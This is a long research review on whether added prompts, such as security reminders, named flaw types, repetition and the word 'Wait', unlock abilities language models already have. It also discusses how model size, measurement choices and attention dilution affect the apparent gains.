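With the oracle reminder, Opus 4.5 produced 21 fewer working programs than with no reminder. Some losses of this kind are real errors, but a small rerun by Farinha suggests that the tests cause others. In the rerun, Opus 4.5 wrote one program for each of the 28 scenarios under each of three prompts: no reminder, the oracle reminder, and a list of general security requirements. A separate agent, which did not see the tests, selected the requirements for each task from a manual Farinha had written.

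| Prompt | Correct, out of 28 | Correct and secure, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 26 | 17 |
| List of requirements | 21 | 18 |
| Oracle reminder | 27 | 23 |

With the list, the model failed six tasks that it had passed without a reminder. Two of the six programs contained plain coding errors. The other four were stricter than the tests allowed. For example, one required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". Another did not start because the benchmark supplied an 11-character secret key. A security engineer might prefer these two programs to the ones that passed.

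Farinha then replaced such test values with more realistic ones in a related experiment, in which a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the programs. In one framework, the number of correct and secure programs written with the requirements rose from 16 to 20, compared with 17 without them. In another, it rose from 17 to 19, the same as without them. Farinha chose the new values after seeing the results, so the new counts show that strict tests can hide a gain but don't reliably measure its size.

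The requirements also made the model add precautions that no test checked. A text search found limits on the rate or size of requests in 16 of the 28 programs, and in none of those written without a reminder. In 21 programs, the model switched off the automatic documentation pages. These changes look partly like a general shift towards caution.

A long list of precautions can still miss the flaw that matters. In one scenario, an attacker could stall the program with a text pattern that takes extremely long to process. None of the 41 requirements retrieved for that task covered this, and the program failed the test, as it had without a reminder. With the oracle reminder, which named the flaw, the model prevented it. This is a single case, but the model evidently could already write the defence and had to be told which flaw to prevent.

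### Models that gained little

*SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models and found much less benefit from a generic reminder. It used BaxBench and CWEval, a benchmark of smaller coding tasks with separate tests for function and security. The table shows the percentage of programs that were both correct and secure with no reminder, with a generic reminder, and with no reminder after security training.

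| Model | CWEval: none, reminder, trained | BaxBench: none, reminder, trained |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2, 54.1, 62.2 | 18.4, 18.1, 22.0 |
| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9, 41.8, 54.1 | 15.7, 16.1, 17.3 |
| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6, 31.1, 37.1 | 7.3, 7.2, 9.3 |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8, 45.7, 49.2 | 8.1, 8.6, 10.1 |

On BaxBench, the reminder changed the score by at most half a point. A model that writes few working programs has little room to gain on this measure, which explains only part of this result. Among working programs, the reminder raised the share that were secure from 65% to 78% for Opus 4.5 but left it at 64% for QwQ. QwQ is a reasoning model, so being one is not enough to benefit from the reminder.

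The untrained models produced too few working backends to measure, so Wang and colleagues first trained all four on tasks in the BaxBench format, using solutions that passed functional tests. This training may have made the models less responsive to a security reminder.

On CWEval, QwQ and Llama gained about 5 or 6 points, but Qwen 32B-D lost 5. The secure share of its working programs barely changed, so the loss came mainly from programs that no longer worked. A security reminder can also lower scores when it isn't needed. On LiveCodeBench, a set of ordinary programming problems, it lowered o4-mini's score from 73.1% to 69.0% and o3's by 6 or 7 points.

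One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows how a reminder can fail. The task is to generate "Welcome" followed by a username for display on a web page. If the program inserts the name unchanged, an attacker can register a name that contains code, and the page will run it. QwQ's reasoning addressed security only when the prompt included a reminder, and even then its only precaution was to remove spaces around the name, which doesn't prevent the attack.

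QwQ's written reasoning on CWEval follows the same pattern. The reminder raised the share of passages with any security-related word from 45.5% to 67.7%, but coverage of words tied to the actual flaw rose only from 14.5% to 21.7%. Keyword counts are a crude measure of reasoning, but they suggest that the reminder turned QwQ's reasoning toward security more often without reliably leading it to the actual flaw.

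### Does it matter which flaw the prompt names?

If a model knows how to defend against a security flaw but overlooks the risk, a reminder should help only if it names that flaw. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a method called BRACE. A language model reads the task and predicts which types of flaw could arise. BRACE looks these up in a public catalogue of software weaknesses and adds their descriptions and recommended defences to the prompt. The model under test then writes the code.

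The main test used four open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and each model was tested in three programming languages. The figures are the average percentage of programs judged safe.

| Addition to the prompt | Judged safe |
|---|---|
| Generic reminder | 33.9% |
| Randomly chosen flaw types, with descriptions and defences | 44.2% |
| Predicted flaw types, names only | 88.0% |
| Predicted flaw types, with descriptions and defences | 91.2% |

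The random condition used the same catalogue, format and number of flaws as BRACE. It beat the generic reminder by about 10 points, perhaps because the longer security text had some effect or because a random flaw was occasionally the right one. Relevant flaws added another 47 points, so most of the improvement over the generic reminder came from relevance. Relevance mattered much less for Gemma 3 12B writing C++, which already scored 81.0% with the generic reminder and 87.3% with random flaws.

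The result for names alone is the best evidence here of latent knowledge. A name such as "buffer overflow" doesn't explain how to prevent one, so the models must have supplied most of the defences themselves. But a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, had chosen which flaws to name. When the small models had to find and repair the flaws in their own drafts, they reached only 54.9%. They seem to have known more about fixing flaws than about finding them. Gemma 4 31B could do both, since it wrote safe C++ and Java more than 95% of the time when given its own predictions.

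These safety figures need some caution because nobody ran the programs. Instead, a small language model trained to tell safe code from unsafe code judged them. It agreed with human labels on 83.8% of a sample of 142 generated Python programs. A program could also pass without doing what the user asked. In one task, the user asks for a C++ program that copies "This is a long string" into a space for ten characters, with a command that doesn't check the length, and prints it. With BRACE, the model wrote a program that avoids overflowing the space but prints only "This is a", which isn't quite what the user requested.

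Six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote safe code on average 21.8% of the time with no reminder, 84.3% with a generic one and 95.4% with BRACE. The generic reminder achieved about 85% of BRACE's gain, close to the fraction for Opus 4.5 on BaxBench. This gain shows that the models were capable of using safer methods. However, some tasks explicitly requested an unsafe command, so the models may have scored very low without a reminder partly because they followed instructions, and not just because they overlooked the risk.

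Xu and colleagues also ran Gemma 4 31B on BaxBench tasks in Python, JavaScript and Go, testing the programs with real exploits instead of a judge. The share of programs that were both correct and secure rose from 33.8% with no reminder to 37.3% with a generic one and 42.2% with BRACE, so the generic reminder produced about two fifths of BRACE's gain. The share that worked, whether or not they were secure, fell from 65.9% to 64.6% and 62.0%. The benefit of BRACE's relevant hints varied by language. Its advantage over no reminder was 20 points in Go but less than 1 point in JavaScript.

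### What training added

Wang and colleagues tried to train models to look for security flaws without a reminder. They collected 1,327 programming problems whose solutions could contain such flaws. For each problem, they prompted DeepSeek-R1 to list possible flaws, draft the code, and then check and revise it. They then fine-tuned the other models on this reasoning and code but left out the security instructions, so that the models would learn to do the same after an ordinary request.

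Training improved all four models on both benchmarks, as the earlier table shows. On CWEval, the detailed prompt alone raised QwQ's score by 12.5 points to 60.7%, while training raised it by 14.0 points. The untrained model could therefore achieve most of that gain when the prompt supplied a procedure. On BaxBench, the same prompt added nothing, while training added 3.6 points.

Some of the gain from training may have come from knowledge in DeepSeek-R1's solutions that QwQ lacked. Training QwQ on solutions it had produced itself with the detailed prompt raised its CWEval score from 48.2% to 56.8%, about three fifths of the gain from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Since these examples contained only QwQ's own work, that part of the gain probably came from knowledge it already had. Training Qwen 32B-D on its own solutions raised its score by only 0.7 points.

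The improvement also spread to flaws that weren't in the training examples. When Wang and colleagues trained QwQ only on flaws in which an attacker slips commands into a program's input, it also got better at avoiding memory errors. Training on memory errors likewise helped it avoid the command flaws. The examples are unlikely to have taught QwQ defences against flaws they didn't cover, so it had probably learned to look for dangers and then used defences it could already write.

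### When naming the flaw isn't enough

In BaxBench, models write programs from scratch, but programmers often add features to large existing codebases. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 such features from real open-source projects, which average 236,000 lines of code. A human programmer originally wrote each feature with a security flaw that someone later fixed. An agent has to implement the feature itself, and its code must pass both the project's functional tests and tests for the original flaw.

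The researchers gave Claude 4 Sonnet, running in a scaffold called SWE-agent, three prompts. All of their ordinary runs included a generic security reminder, so the study shows what more specific help added but not what the reminder itself achieved.

| Prompt | Correct | Correct and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent first picks the likely flaw types from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
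| Prompt names the true flaw type | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Naming the true flaw type added only about six correct and secure solutions out of 186. Nearly three quarters of the working solutions were still insecure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that two effects nearly cancel out. When the agent picked the flaw types itself, it made some insecure solutions secure but broke others that had been correct and secure, perhaps because it concentrated on security and missed other requirements.

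Newer agents are much better at writing working features, but the gap between working code and secure code remains. Endor Labs, a software security company, reported that Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code passed the functional tests on 82.6% of tasks in its version of the benchmark, but its code was both correct and secure on only 19.6% of tasks. The best agent Endor Labs had tested, Cursor with Fable 5, was correct and secure on 29%.

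Failing to think of the danger explains only some of the insecure code. When Claude 4 Sonnet picked the flaw types itself, it listed about seven per task, although a task usually had only one. Its lists included, on average, 67% of the true flaw types when the solution was secure and 56% when the solution worked but was insecure. So the agent often listed the right flaw and still wrote code that contained it.

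In one failure under the generic reminder, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used web framework. Its version returned an answer immediately when an account had no usable password. The secure version runs a fake check first, so that every answer takes about the same time. Without that delay, an attacker can time the responses to find out which usernames exist. To prevent this, the agent had to work out how its function would affect the whole login process, which the name of a flaw type doesn't explain.

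## Do small or large models gain more?

A generic security reminder led Claude Opus 4.5 to write secure programs much more often, but did almost nothing for four smaller open-weight models on the same benchmark. This fits one common expectation, that larger models gain more because they have learned more and so have more unused ability for a prompt to bring out. It is also reasonable to expect small models to gain more. A small model may have an ability but fail a test because it misreads the question or can't produce the required format. A prompt that fixes these problems should help it more than a large model that rarely has them. Published results support both expectations, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure a gain and which models they compare.

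### Harder and easier tests of the same ability

The best evidence that awkward tests hurt small models more comes from *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024). Hu and Frank borrowed the idea of task demands from developmental psychology, where it means the difficulties of a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, although they can't yet talk. A psychologist who tested only their speech would conclude that they didn't know the word.

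Hu and Frank tested four abilities, each with a harder and an easier method.

| Ability | Harder method | Easier method |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | The model writes the missing digits | Researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to listed answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | The model writes its answer | Researchers compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one |
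| Predicting the last word of a passage | The prompt asks which word comes next | Researchers read off the probability of the right word directly |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | The prompt asks which of two sentences is more correct | Researchers compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is the tempting answer. The harder method requires the model to write the right amount, while the easier one only requires it to assign a higher probability to $1.50 than to $3.

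They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. For three of the abilities, they measured the gap between the methods in log odds:

gap = ln[e / (1 − e)] − ln[h / (1 − h)],

where e is accuracy with the easier method and h is accuracy with the harder one. If a small model scores 50% and 20%, its gap is 0 − (−1.39) = 1.39. A large model that scores 90% and 80% has a gap of 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81. For word prediction, they compared log probabilities instead.

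The gap generally shrank as models grew, and statistical tests confirmed this for every ability except resisting tempting answers. Hu and Frank also tested ten training snapshots of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model. Both abilities they checked showed up earlier in training when tested with the easier method.

These results matter for claims that a model lacks an ability, because a smaller model may have the ability but be unable to handle the test. If a researcher uses only the harder method and finds an ability in a 70-billion-parameter model but not in a 7-billion-parameter one, that doesn't show that the ability appears somewhere between those sizes.

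Guessing may account for part of the gap. A model that answers at random will pick the right one of two answers about half the time, but it will almost never write the right answer. This makes the gap widest in the weakest models, which is the pattern Hu and Frank predicted. The results for word prediction and grammar are more convincing because guessing can't explain them. Word prediction offers no options to choose from, and for grammar both methods give the same 50% chance of guessing correctly.

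Later work shows that a prompt doesn't always remove the obstacle. In an n-back test, the subject sees a series of items and says whether each one matches the item n steps earlier. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found that weak models made errors consistent with a different value of n, even after detailed instructions and demonstrations. Their low scores are therefore poor evidence about their memory.

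An easier answer format can also lower scores. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), fine-tuned models seemed to have lost 3.0 points on commonsense questions. When the researchers repeated the 300 questions and asked for only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim. On logic questions, however, the letter-only format lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

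Hu and Frank changed the method of testing rather than adding reminders. A reminder usually leaves the test unchanged and gives the model one more sentence to interpret. Hu and Frank's results therefore show that small models have more ability than their scores reflect, but not that a reminder will reveal it.

### Ceilings, floors and the choice of measure

A prompt can have the same effect on every model and still appear to help models of one size more. In this invented example, the prompt doubles the odds of a correct answer for all three models.

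| Model | Plain prompt | With the addition | Gain in points | Relative rise in score | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.0% | 3.9% | 1.9 | 96% | 2% |
| Medium | 50.0% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 33% | 33% |
| Large | 96.0% | 98.0% | 2.0 | 2% | 49% |

The medium model gains by far the most percentage points. The large model has only four points left to gain, and the small model scores so low that even doubling its odds of success adds few points. Small models would appear to benefit most if an evaluator reported the relative rise in score, and large models would if the evaluator reported the share of errors removed.

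At an extreme floor, every measure fails, as in the negotiations where Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed no deals with or without a countdown.

In *PRIME* (2026), a structured prompt raised average accuracy from 37.4% to 90.0%. The paper concludes from relative improvements that smaller models benefit disproportionately, but it also notes that the gain in percentage points was roughly constant across models, apart from ceiling effects.

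The choice of measure matters just as much in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025). Each of its 18 problems begins with a short story, such as one about a teacher who sets fire to the principal's office after the principal raises his own salary but not hers. For that story, the model has to choose the better analogy from two stories about a sailor who attacks his captain's cabin. The sailor acts out of revenge in only one of them.

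With the ordinary prompt, the models had to answer in a single word. With the enhanced prompt, they first wrote hints for themselves and then answered with the hints in view. Each model attempted every problem 100 times with each prompt.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With its own hints | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% | 74.1% | 4.0 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 88.5% | 6.2 | 35% |
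| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 74.7% | 9.4 | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.4% | 91.5% | 6.1 | 42% |

The larger GPT model gained more points than the smaller one, but the smaller Llama model gained more points than the larger one. In both families, the hints removed a larger share of the larger model's errors. With only 18 problems, any of these differences could come from a few stories. The hints also gave much more help than a reminder would. The published example compares the stories in detail and nearly gives away the answer, so the gain probably resembles the one from letting a model reason in writing.

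### Comparisons within one family

Comparing models from one family removes some of the differences other than size. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), detailed prompts written by GPT-4o improved the performance of the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models by 7.88%, 5.33% and 3.95%. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gained more from reworded prompts than Llama 3 70B did on 19 of 24 families of tasks.

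A much shorter addition gave a similar result on questions from a patent attorney exam. *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025) added the line "Please answer the question with justifications." Smaller models improved substantially, but the benefit shrank with size and was small or absent for the largest. The paper suggests that large models already reason without being asked and have less room to improve. Both are plausible, but a model that scores near the maximum may also have more ability than the test can measure.

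A more elaborate method also seemed to favour small models. *Let's Argue Both Sides* (Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy, 2024) asked nine models, on nine tasks, to argue for and against every possible answer and then choose the one with the strongest case. The average gain over asking the question alone was 4.66 points for models below 7 billion parameters, 4.94 for a middle group that included GPT-4o-mini and models of 7 or 8 billion, and 0.45 for the largest.

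The group of largest models contained only two, Llama 3 70B and Aya 35B, which come from different developers. Much of the small models' advantage came from one task, a test of gender bias called DiFair. Both Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, scored 0.0% on it without the method and about 55% with it. Gemma 2B's entire average gain came from this task, since its average over the other eight fell by about one point.

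The two Llama 3 models allow a fairer comparison. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy also tried a version of the method in which the model states what would have to be true for each answer to be right. The figures are average gains in points over prompting with only the question, first for the 8-billion-parameter model and then for the 70-billion-parameter one.

| Version | All nine tasks: 8B, 70B | Without DiFair: 8B, 70B |
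|---|---|---|
| Arguments for and against | 5.0, 4.3 | 1.1, 4.7 |
| Underlying assumptions | 7.2, 1.8 | 3.9, 2.7 |

Leaving out one task reverses the order for the first version and narrows the difference for the second. The published table may also contain an error, because Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 1.5B have identical scores on another task under all four prompts. The study shows that arguing both sides can help some small models, but it is weak evidence for a general effect of model size.

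### Did brevity reveal ability in large models?

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, argues that large models are more capable but that ordinary prompts hide this. Hakim tested 31 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with at most 10 billion parameters outscored those with at least 70 billion by more than five points.

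Hakim then gave these 115 problems to three small and four large models, once with the ordinary prompts and once with prompts asking for brief answers. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. The large models overtook the small ones on only two of the benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, which together supplied 24 of the problems, and remained behind on the rest.

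Part of this recovery could come from how Hakim chose the problems. A model might solve 900 of 1,000 problems with either of two prompts but make unrelated mistakes with each. If an evaluator selects the 100 problems it missed with the first prompt, its accuracy on them will rise from 0% to about 90% with the second. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Hakim removed random choice from the models' outputs, so a model repeats its mistakes when given the same prompt, but new wording can still change which problems it misses.

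By the same logic, the small models' scores should have fallen, because the selection favoured problems they had solved. They fell only 3.1 points, so selection may not explain the whole result. Hakim could have checked by trying a neutral rewording on the same 115 problems, or by asking for brief answers to all 1,485.

Grading is another likely cause. On multiple-choice questions, the grading program searched for an option's letter and marked the reply wrong if it found no clear answer. Only the brief prompt included an instruction to give a letter. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the ordinary prompt already included an instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No", and the gap barely changed with the brief prompt, from 23.5 points to 24.3. This would be expected if much of the recovery elsewhere came from answers that the program could read.

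This explanation doesn't cover GSM8K, because the brief maths prompt didn't specify an answer format. Replies to GSM8K problems could hit the 512-token limit before reaching an answer, but it's hard to say more with only 13 problems. Hakim also chose large models that tended to over-elaborate, and therefore calls the overall reduction in the gap an upper bound.

### Size, release date and training

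Newer models are often larger, but they have also had different training. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* compares three OpenAI models and describes a "Prompting Inversion" as they become more capable. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a longer one told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and avoid outside common sense. The table shows accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems, and its last column shows GPT-5's accuracy on 1,317.

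| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5, full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.0% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.4% |
| Rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.0% |

The rules prompt beat the step-by-step prompt by four problems on GPT-4o. Even if the rules fixed four answers and broke none, chance would produce such a one-sided result about one time in eight. The grading also favoured the rules. The program first looked for the words "Final Answer:", which only the rules prompt required, and otherwise usually took the last number in the reply. It could read "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. One reply that the paper presents as a step-by-step failure on GPT-4o reaches the correct total of 540 metres.

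GPT-5 scored 2.4 points lower with the rules than with the simpler prompt. That is a difference of 31 problems, which is harder to put down to chance. In one case, the rules led GPT-5 to read "two times older" as adding twice the age, when the problem meant twice as old. Still, GPT-5 did exactly as well with the rules as with the question alone.

The step-by-step prompt removed a similar share of each model's errors: 36% for GPT-4o-mini, 42% for GPT-4o and, on the full benchmark, 39% for GPT-5. Its gain shrank from 5 points to 2.4 mainly because GPT-5 made fewer errors without the prompt.

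None of this evidence isolates the effect of size, because OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models and they differ in training as well as capability. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) found that newer GPT models gained less from structured prompts and sometimes lost accuracy, while Qwen models still benefited substantially from worked examples. If newer models needed less help simply because they were more capable, the gains should have shrunk in both families.

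Training can also change the result when size stays the same. In Hu and Frank's experiment with OLMo, the gap between the easier and harder methods shrank during training. Comparing models within a family doesn't always separate the effect of size from that of training, because the larger model may also have been trained on more text. Google trained the larger of the two Gemma models that Hu and Frank used on three times as much text as the smaller one. Pythia's developers used the same amount of text for every size, and Pythia was the only family whose gap stayed fairly flat on both reasoning tasks.

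Studies of scaffolds have had similar problems. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) compared lighter and stricter scaffolds over 432 runs. The leading chat model did better with a lighter scaffold and the leading reasoning model with a stricter one, so capability alone didn't predict how much structure helped. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters and found that the apparent trend with size depended on how it calculated the scaffold's advantage. It concludes that a claim about size needs tasks the largest model hasn't mastered, baselines above the floor, and either two model families at every size or a trend measured within one family.

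### The answer for each kind of prompt

None of these experiments tests pure reminders on several sizes of model from the same family and release. The security results suggest that more capable models gain more when a reminder leaves most of the work to the model. That is a reasonable working expectation, but the models compared differ in much more than size.

Neither small nor large models consistently gain more from general instructions to reason. Small models gained more on the patent exam, but for "Let's think step by step", Ariel and colleagues found no trend with model size that held across benchmarks and baselines.

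A hint that supplies the step small models are worst at can help them more than it helps large models. In Xu and colleagues' security experiment, some prompts gave a generic reminder and others named the likely flaws and their defences. Compared with the generic reminder, the specific prompts reduced the number of unsafe programs by about 87% for small open-weight models and 71% for commercial ones. But the models came from different developers, so size is only one possible reason for the difference.

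The best evidence that small models gain more is for detailed procedures, at least in the Llama 3.1 series. Part of that trend may be a ceiling effect, since the larger models probably made fewer errors to begin with. Long lists of rules are riskier with newer models, which may follow a badly worded rule even when they would have understood the problem correctly without it.

Asking for brevity can improve a large model's score if the model rambles or puts its answer where the grading program misses it, but it can also cut reasoning the model needs. The large models Hakim tested scored 66.5% when asked to be brief but 61.7% when told to give only the answer. The small models lost even more when they had to answer immediately.

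## Why can one added word or a repeated prompt change the answer?

Repeating a prompt adds no new facts, and adding a single word such as "Wait" adds almost none, yet either can change a model's score more than many longer additions do. These small changes are useful for studying latent capability because the prompt is unlikely to have supplied the ability. Researchers have traced their effects to the order in which a model reads, the fading influence of early instructions, and corrections that a model can make but doesn't start on its own.

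### Reading the prompt twice

Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers called its internal representation. As part of this, they use a process called attention to draw on other tokens. In most current models, attention draws only on earlier tokens, so a word's representation can't reflect the words after it.

Suppose a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. The model processes the names before it reaches the question, so its representations of them can't depend on the question. When it reaches the question, it can look back at the list only through those representations. If the whole prompt appears twice, the second copy of every name comes after the first copy of the question, so the model can use the question when it processes those names.

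In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested prompt repetition on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using this task, another list task of their own and five standard benchmarks. They asked the models not to reason. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks twice, once with the question first and once with the answer options first, for a total of ten tests per model and 70 in all. Repeating the prompt won 47 of the tests and lost none. On the list of names, it raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%.

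An improvement counted as a win if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in ten. That is a lenient standard, but a change with no effect would produce only about seven significant results in 70 tests, and about half of those would be losses.

Other details also fit the explanation. Repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question than when the question came first. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't improve accuracy, so the extra length alone wasn't enough. The replies didn't get longer either, so the improvement didn't come from extra written reasoning, as many of the gains from "Let's think step by step" do. On the two list tasks, a third copy often helped substantially more than a second.

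When the prompt also asked the model to think step by step, repeating it improved results in only 5 of 28 tests, worsened them in one and made no clear difference in the other 22. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this because written reasoning often starts by restating the question, which gives the model a second copy anyway. They ran their tests in February and March 2025, and newer models that reason by default probably gain less from repetition.

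Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite could evidently find the 25th name with its existing weights, although its results with the ordinary prompt didn't show this. Repeating the prompt gives clearer evidence of a latent capability than most reminders do, because a second copy doesn't point to any feature of the task. A reminder that restates a rule also repeats it, so experiments on reminders could use a prompt that prints the original text twice as a control.

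### Repeating only the question

An earlier study found no benefit from repeating the question. Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, gave five models 500 questions from each of three reading-comprehension datasets and included each question in the prompt one, three or five times. The largest gain was 6 points, for Llama-3.1 8B answering HotpotQA questions without the passages, and no difference was statistically significant.

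The results probably differ mainly because of what the researchers repeated. In the standard version of this experiment, the passage came before every copy of the question, so the model always processed the passage without knowing the question. In the version without a passage, the prompt was little more than a short question, so a second reading had little to improve.

Another of their results is harder to explain. Putting the question both before and after the passage didn't help, even though the model could then read the passage with the question in view. GPT-4o-mini scored 56% on HotpotQA, compared with 58% when the question came only at the end. On SQuAD, a set of questions about single passages, it scored 96% instead of 99%.

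The tasks may account for this. The answer to a reading question is usually a name or phrase that a model can pick out by looking back from the question. Finding the 25th name requires keeping count, which is easier if the question comes before the list. SQuAD scores also left almost no room for improvement, and with 500 questions per dataset, a gain of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. Both teams used GPT-4o-mini, so a simple, direct test would be to repeat the whole prompt, passage included, for Shaier and colleagues' questions.

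### How the influence of a prompt fades

An instruction can also lose influence while the model writes its reply. Its words stay in the input but make up a shrinking share of it. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly this happens.

Xiang took pairs of prompts that differed in, for example, a single word, and put the same human-written text after both. As the model read that text, Xiang compared its internal activity in the two cases. The text was identical, so any remaining difference had to come from the prompt. The difference shrank roughly as

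difference ∝ t^(−α),

where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Beyond the first few layers of the trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7. If α is 0.6, the difference falls to a quarter of its size each time the text becomes ten times as long.

Xiang's explanation is that the prompt's share of the model's attention is diluted as the text grows. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 30-token prompt would receive 30/(30 + t) of it after t tokens of text, which is half after 30 tokens and only 3% after 970. Real models don't spread their attention evenly, so Xiang tested the explanation by altering a small model, Pythia-160m, to attend more to the prompt as the text grew. In a late layer, this lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25, while the same boost to a stretch of text just after the prompt lowered it only to 0.53. Boosting the prompt also made the model 16% worse at predicting text by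 the usual measure.

A milder boost also made models follow instructions more often. Xiang gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct a system prompt to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. With the boost, the share of replies entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost.

The gain was much smaller in a more realistic test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Over eight turns, a user asked in English for the next chapter of a story. Xiang ran 32 conversations in each condition.

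| Extra attention to the system prompt | Conversations entirely in French |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Weaker boost, growing with the length of the text | 84% |
| Stronger boost, growing with the length of the text | 91% |
| Constant boost, same average strength as the weaker one | 84% |
| Constant boost, same average strength as the stronger one | 88% |

The whole range, from 78% to 91%, is a difference of four conversations, and Xiang describes the differences as trends. A constant boost did about as well as one that grew, so the models seem to have benefited simply from more attention to the instruction. As a side effect, the share of single, fixed-length replies whose second half discussed the instruction itself rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

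These experiments changed the model's attention directly and added no text, so they only suggest why a reminder might work. A reminder at the end of a prompt gives the instruction more tokens and puts it closer to the reply, which should offset some of the dilution. That would fit the small gains from the closing sentence in Mittal's study of forgotten formatting rules. But the models Xiang tested for obedience are very small by current standards, and the ones used to measure the decay were not trained to follow instructions. Larger models trained on long conversations may keep following a system prompt much better.

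Xiang also proves that, under certain conditions, the difference between two prompts must eventually shrink about as fast as 1/t. For trained models, this result applies only at lengths far beyond those in the experiments, so it doesn't predict what happens in an ordinary conversation.

A prompt can affect the end of a long reply by shaping the text that comes before it. Xiang let models write freely after different prompts and trained a simple classifier to identify the prompt from a short stretch of the text. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer recognise details or genre, but it still identified the prompt's language more than 80% of the time. The prompt had led the model to start in that language, and each new word then followed text already in it.

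### The same mistake, from the user or the model

Models sometimes fail to use an ability they have, even when everything they need is in their context. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) looked for such cases by putting the same mistake in two different places.

In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the mistake is "The answer is 3." When this sentence is in the user's message, the model corrects it. When Tsui puts the same sentence in the model's own reply and lets the model continue, the model stops without correcting it. The benchmark contains 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which another model inserted an error, and 448 solutions to harder maths problems in which a model had made a genuine error.

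Tsui compares how often a model reaches the right answer in the two cases and calls the gap the blind spot:

B = 1 − A(own) / A(user).

The blind spot is B = 1 − A(own)/A(user), where A(own) is a model's accuracy when the error is in its own reply and A(user) is its accuracy when the error is in the user's message. B averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models, including Qwen3 models with thinking mode switched off. B measures how much less often a model recovers from its own errors than from the user's, not the share of its own errors it leaves uncorrected. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80 = 65%, but leaves 72% of its own errors uncorrected. A weaker model that recovers from 40% and 14% has the same blind spot but leaves 86% uncorrected.

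The models corrected the same errors in the user's message, so ignorance can't explain the gap. This is good evidence of a latent ability, but the two cases differ in more than who made the mistake. The model has to write something after a user's message, whereas its own reply already looks complete after "The answer is 3.", so stopping there is natural. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of position in the conversation.

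### What "Wait" does

When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. That reduction would take a blind spot of 64.5% down to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The table shows accuracy on errors in the model's own reply, averaged over the three datasets. The reasoning versions had no added word.

| Model | No addition | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
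|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

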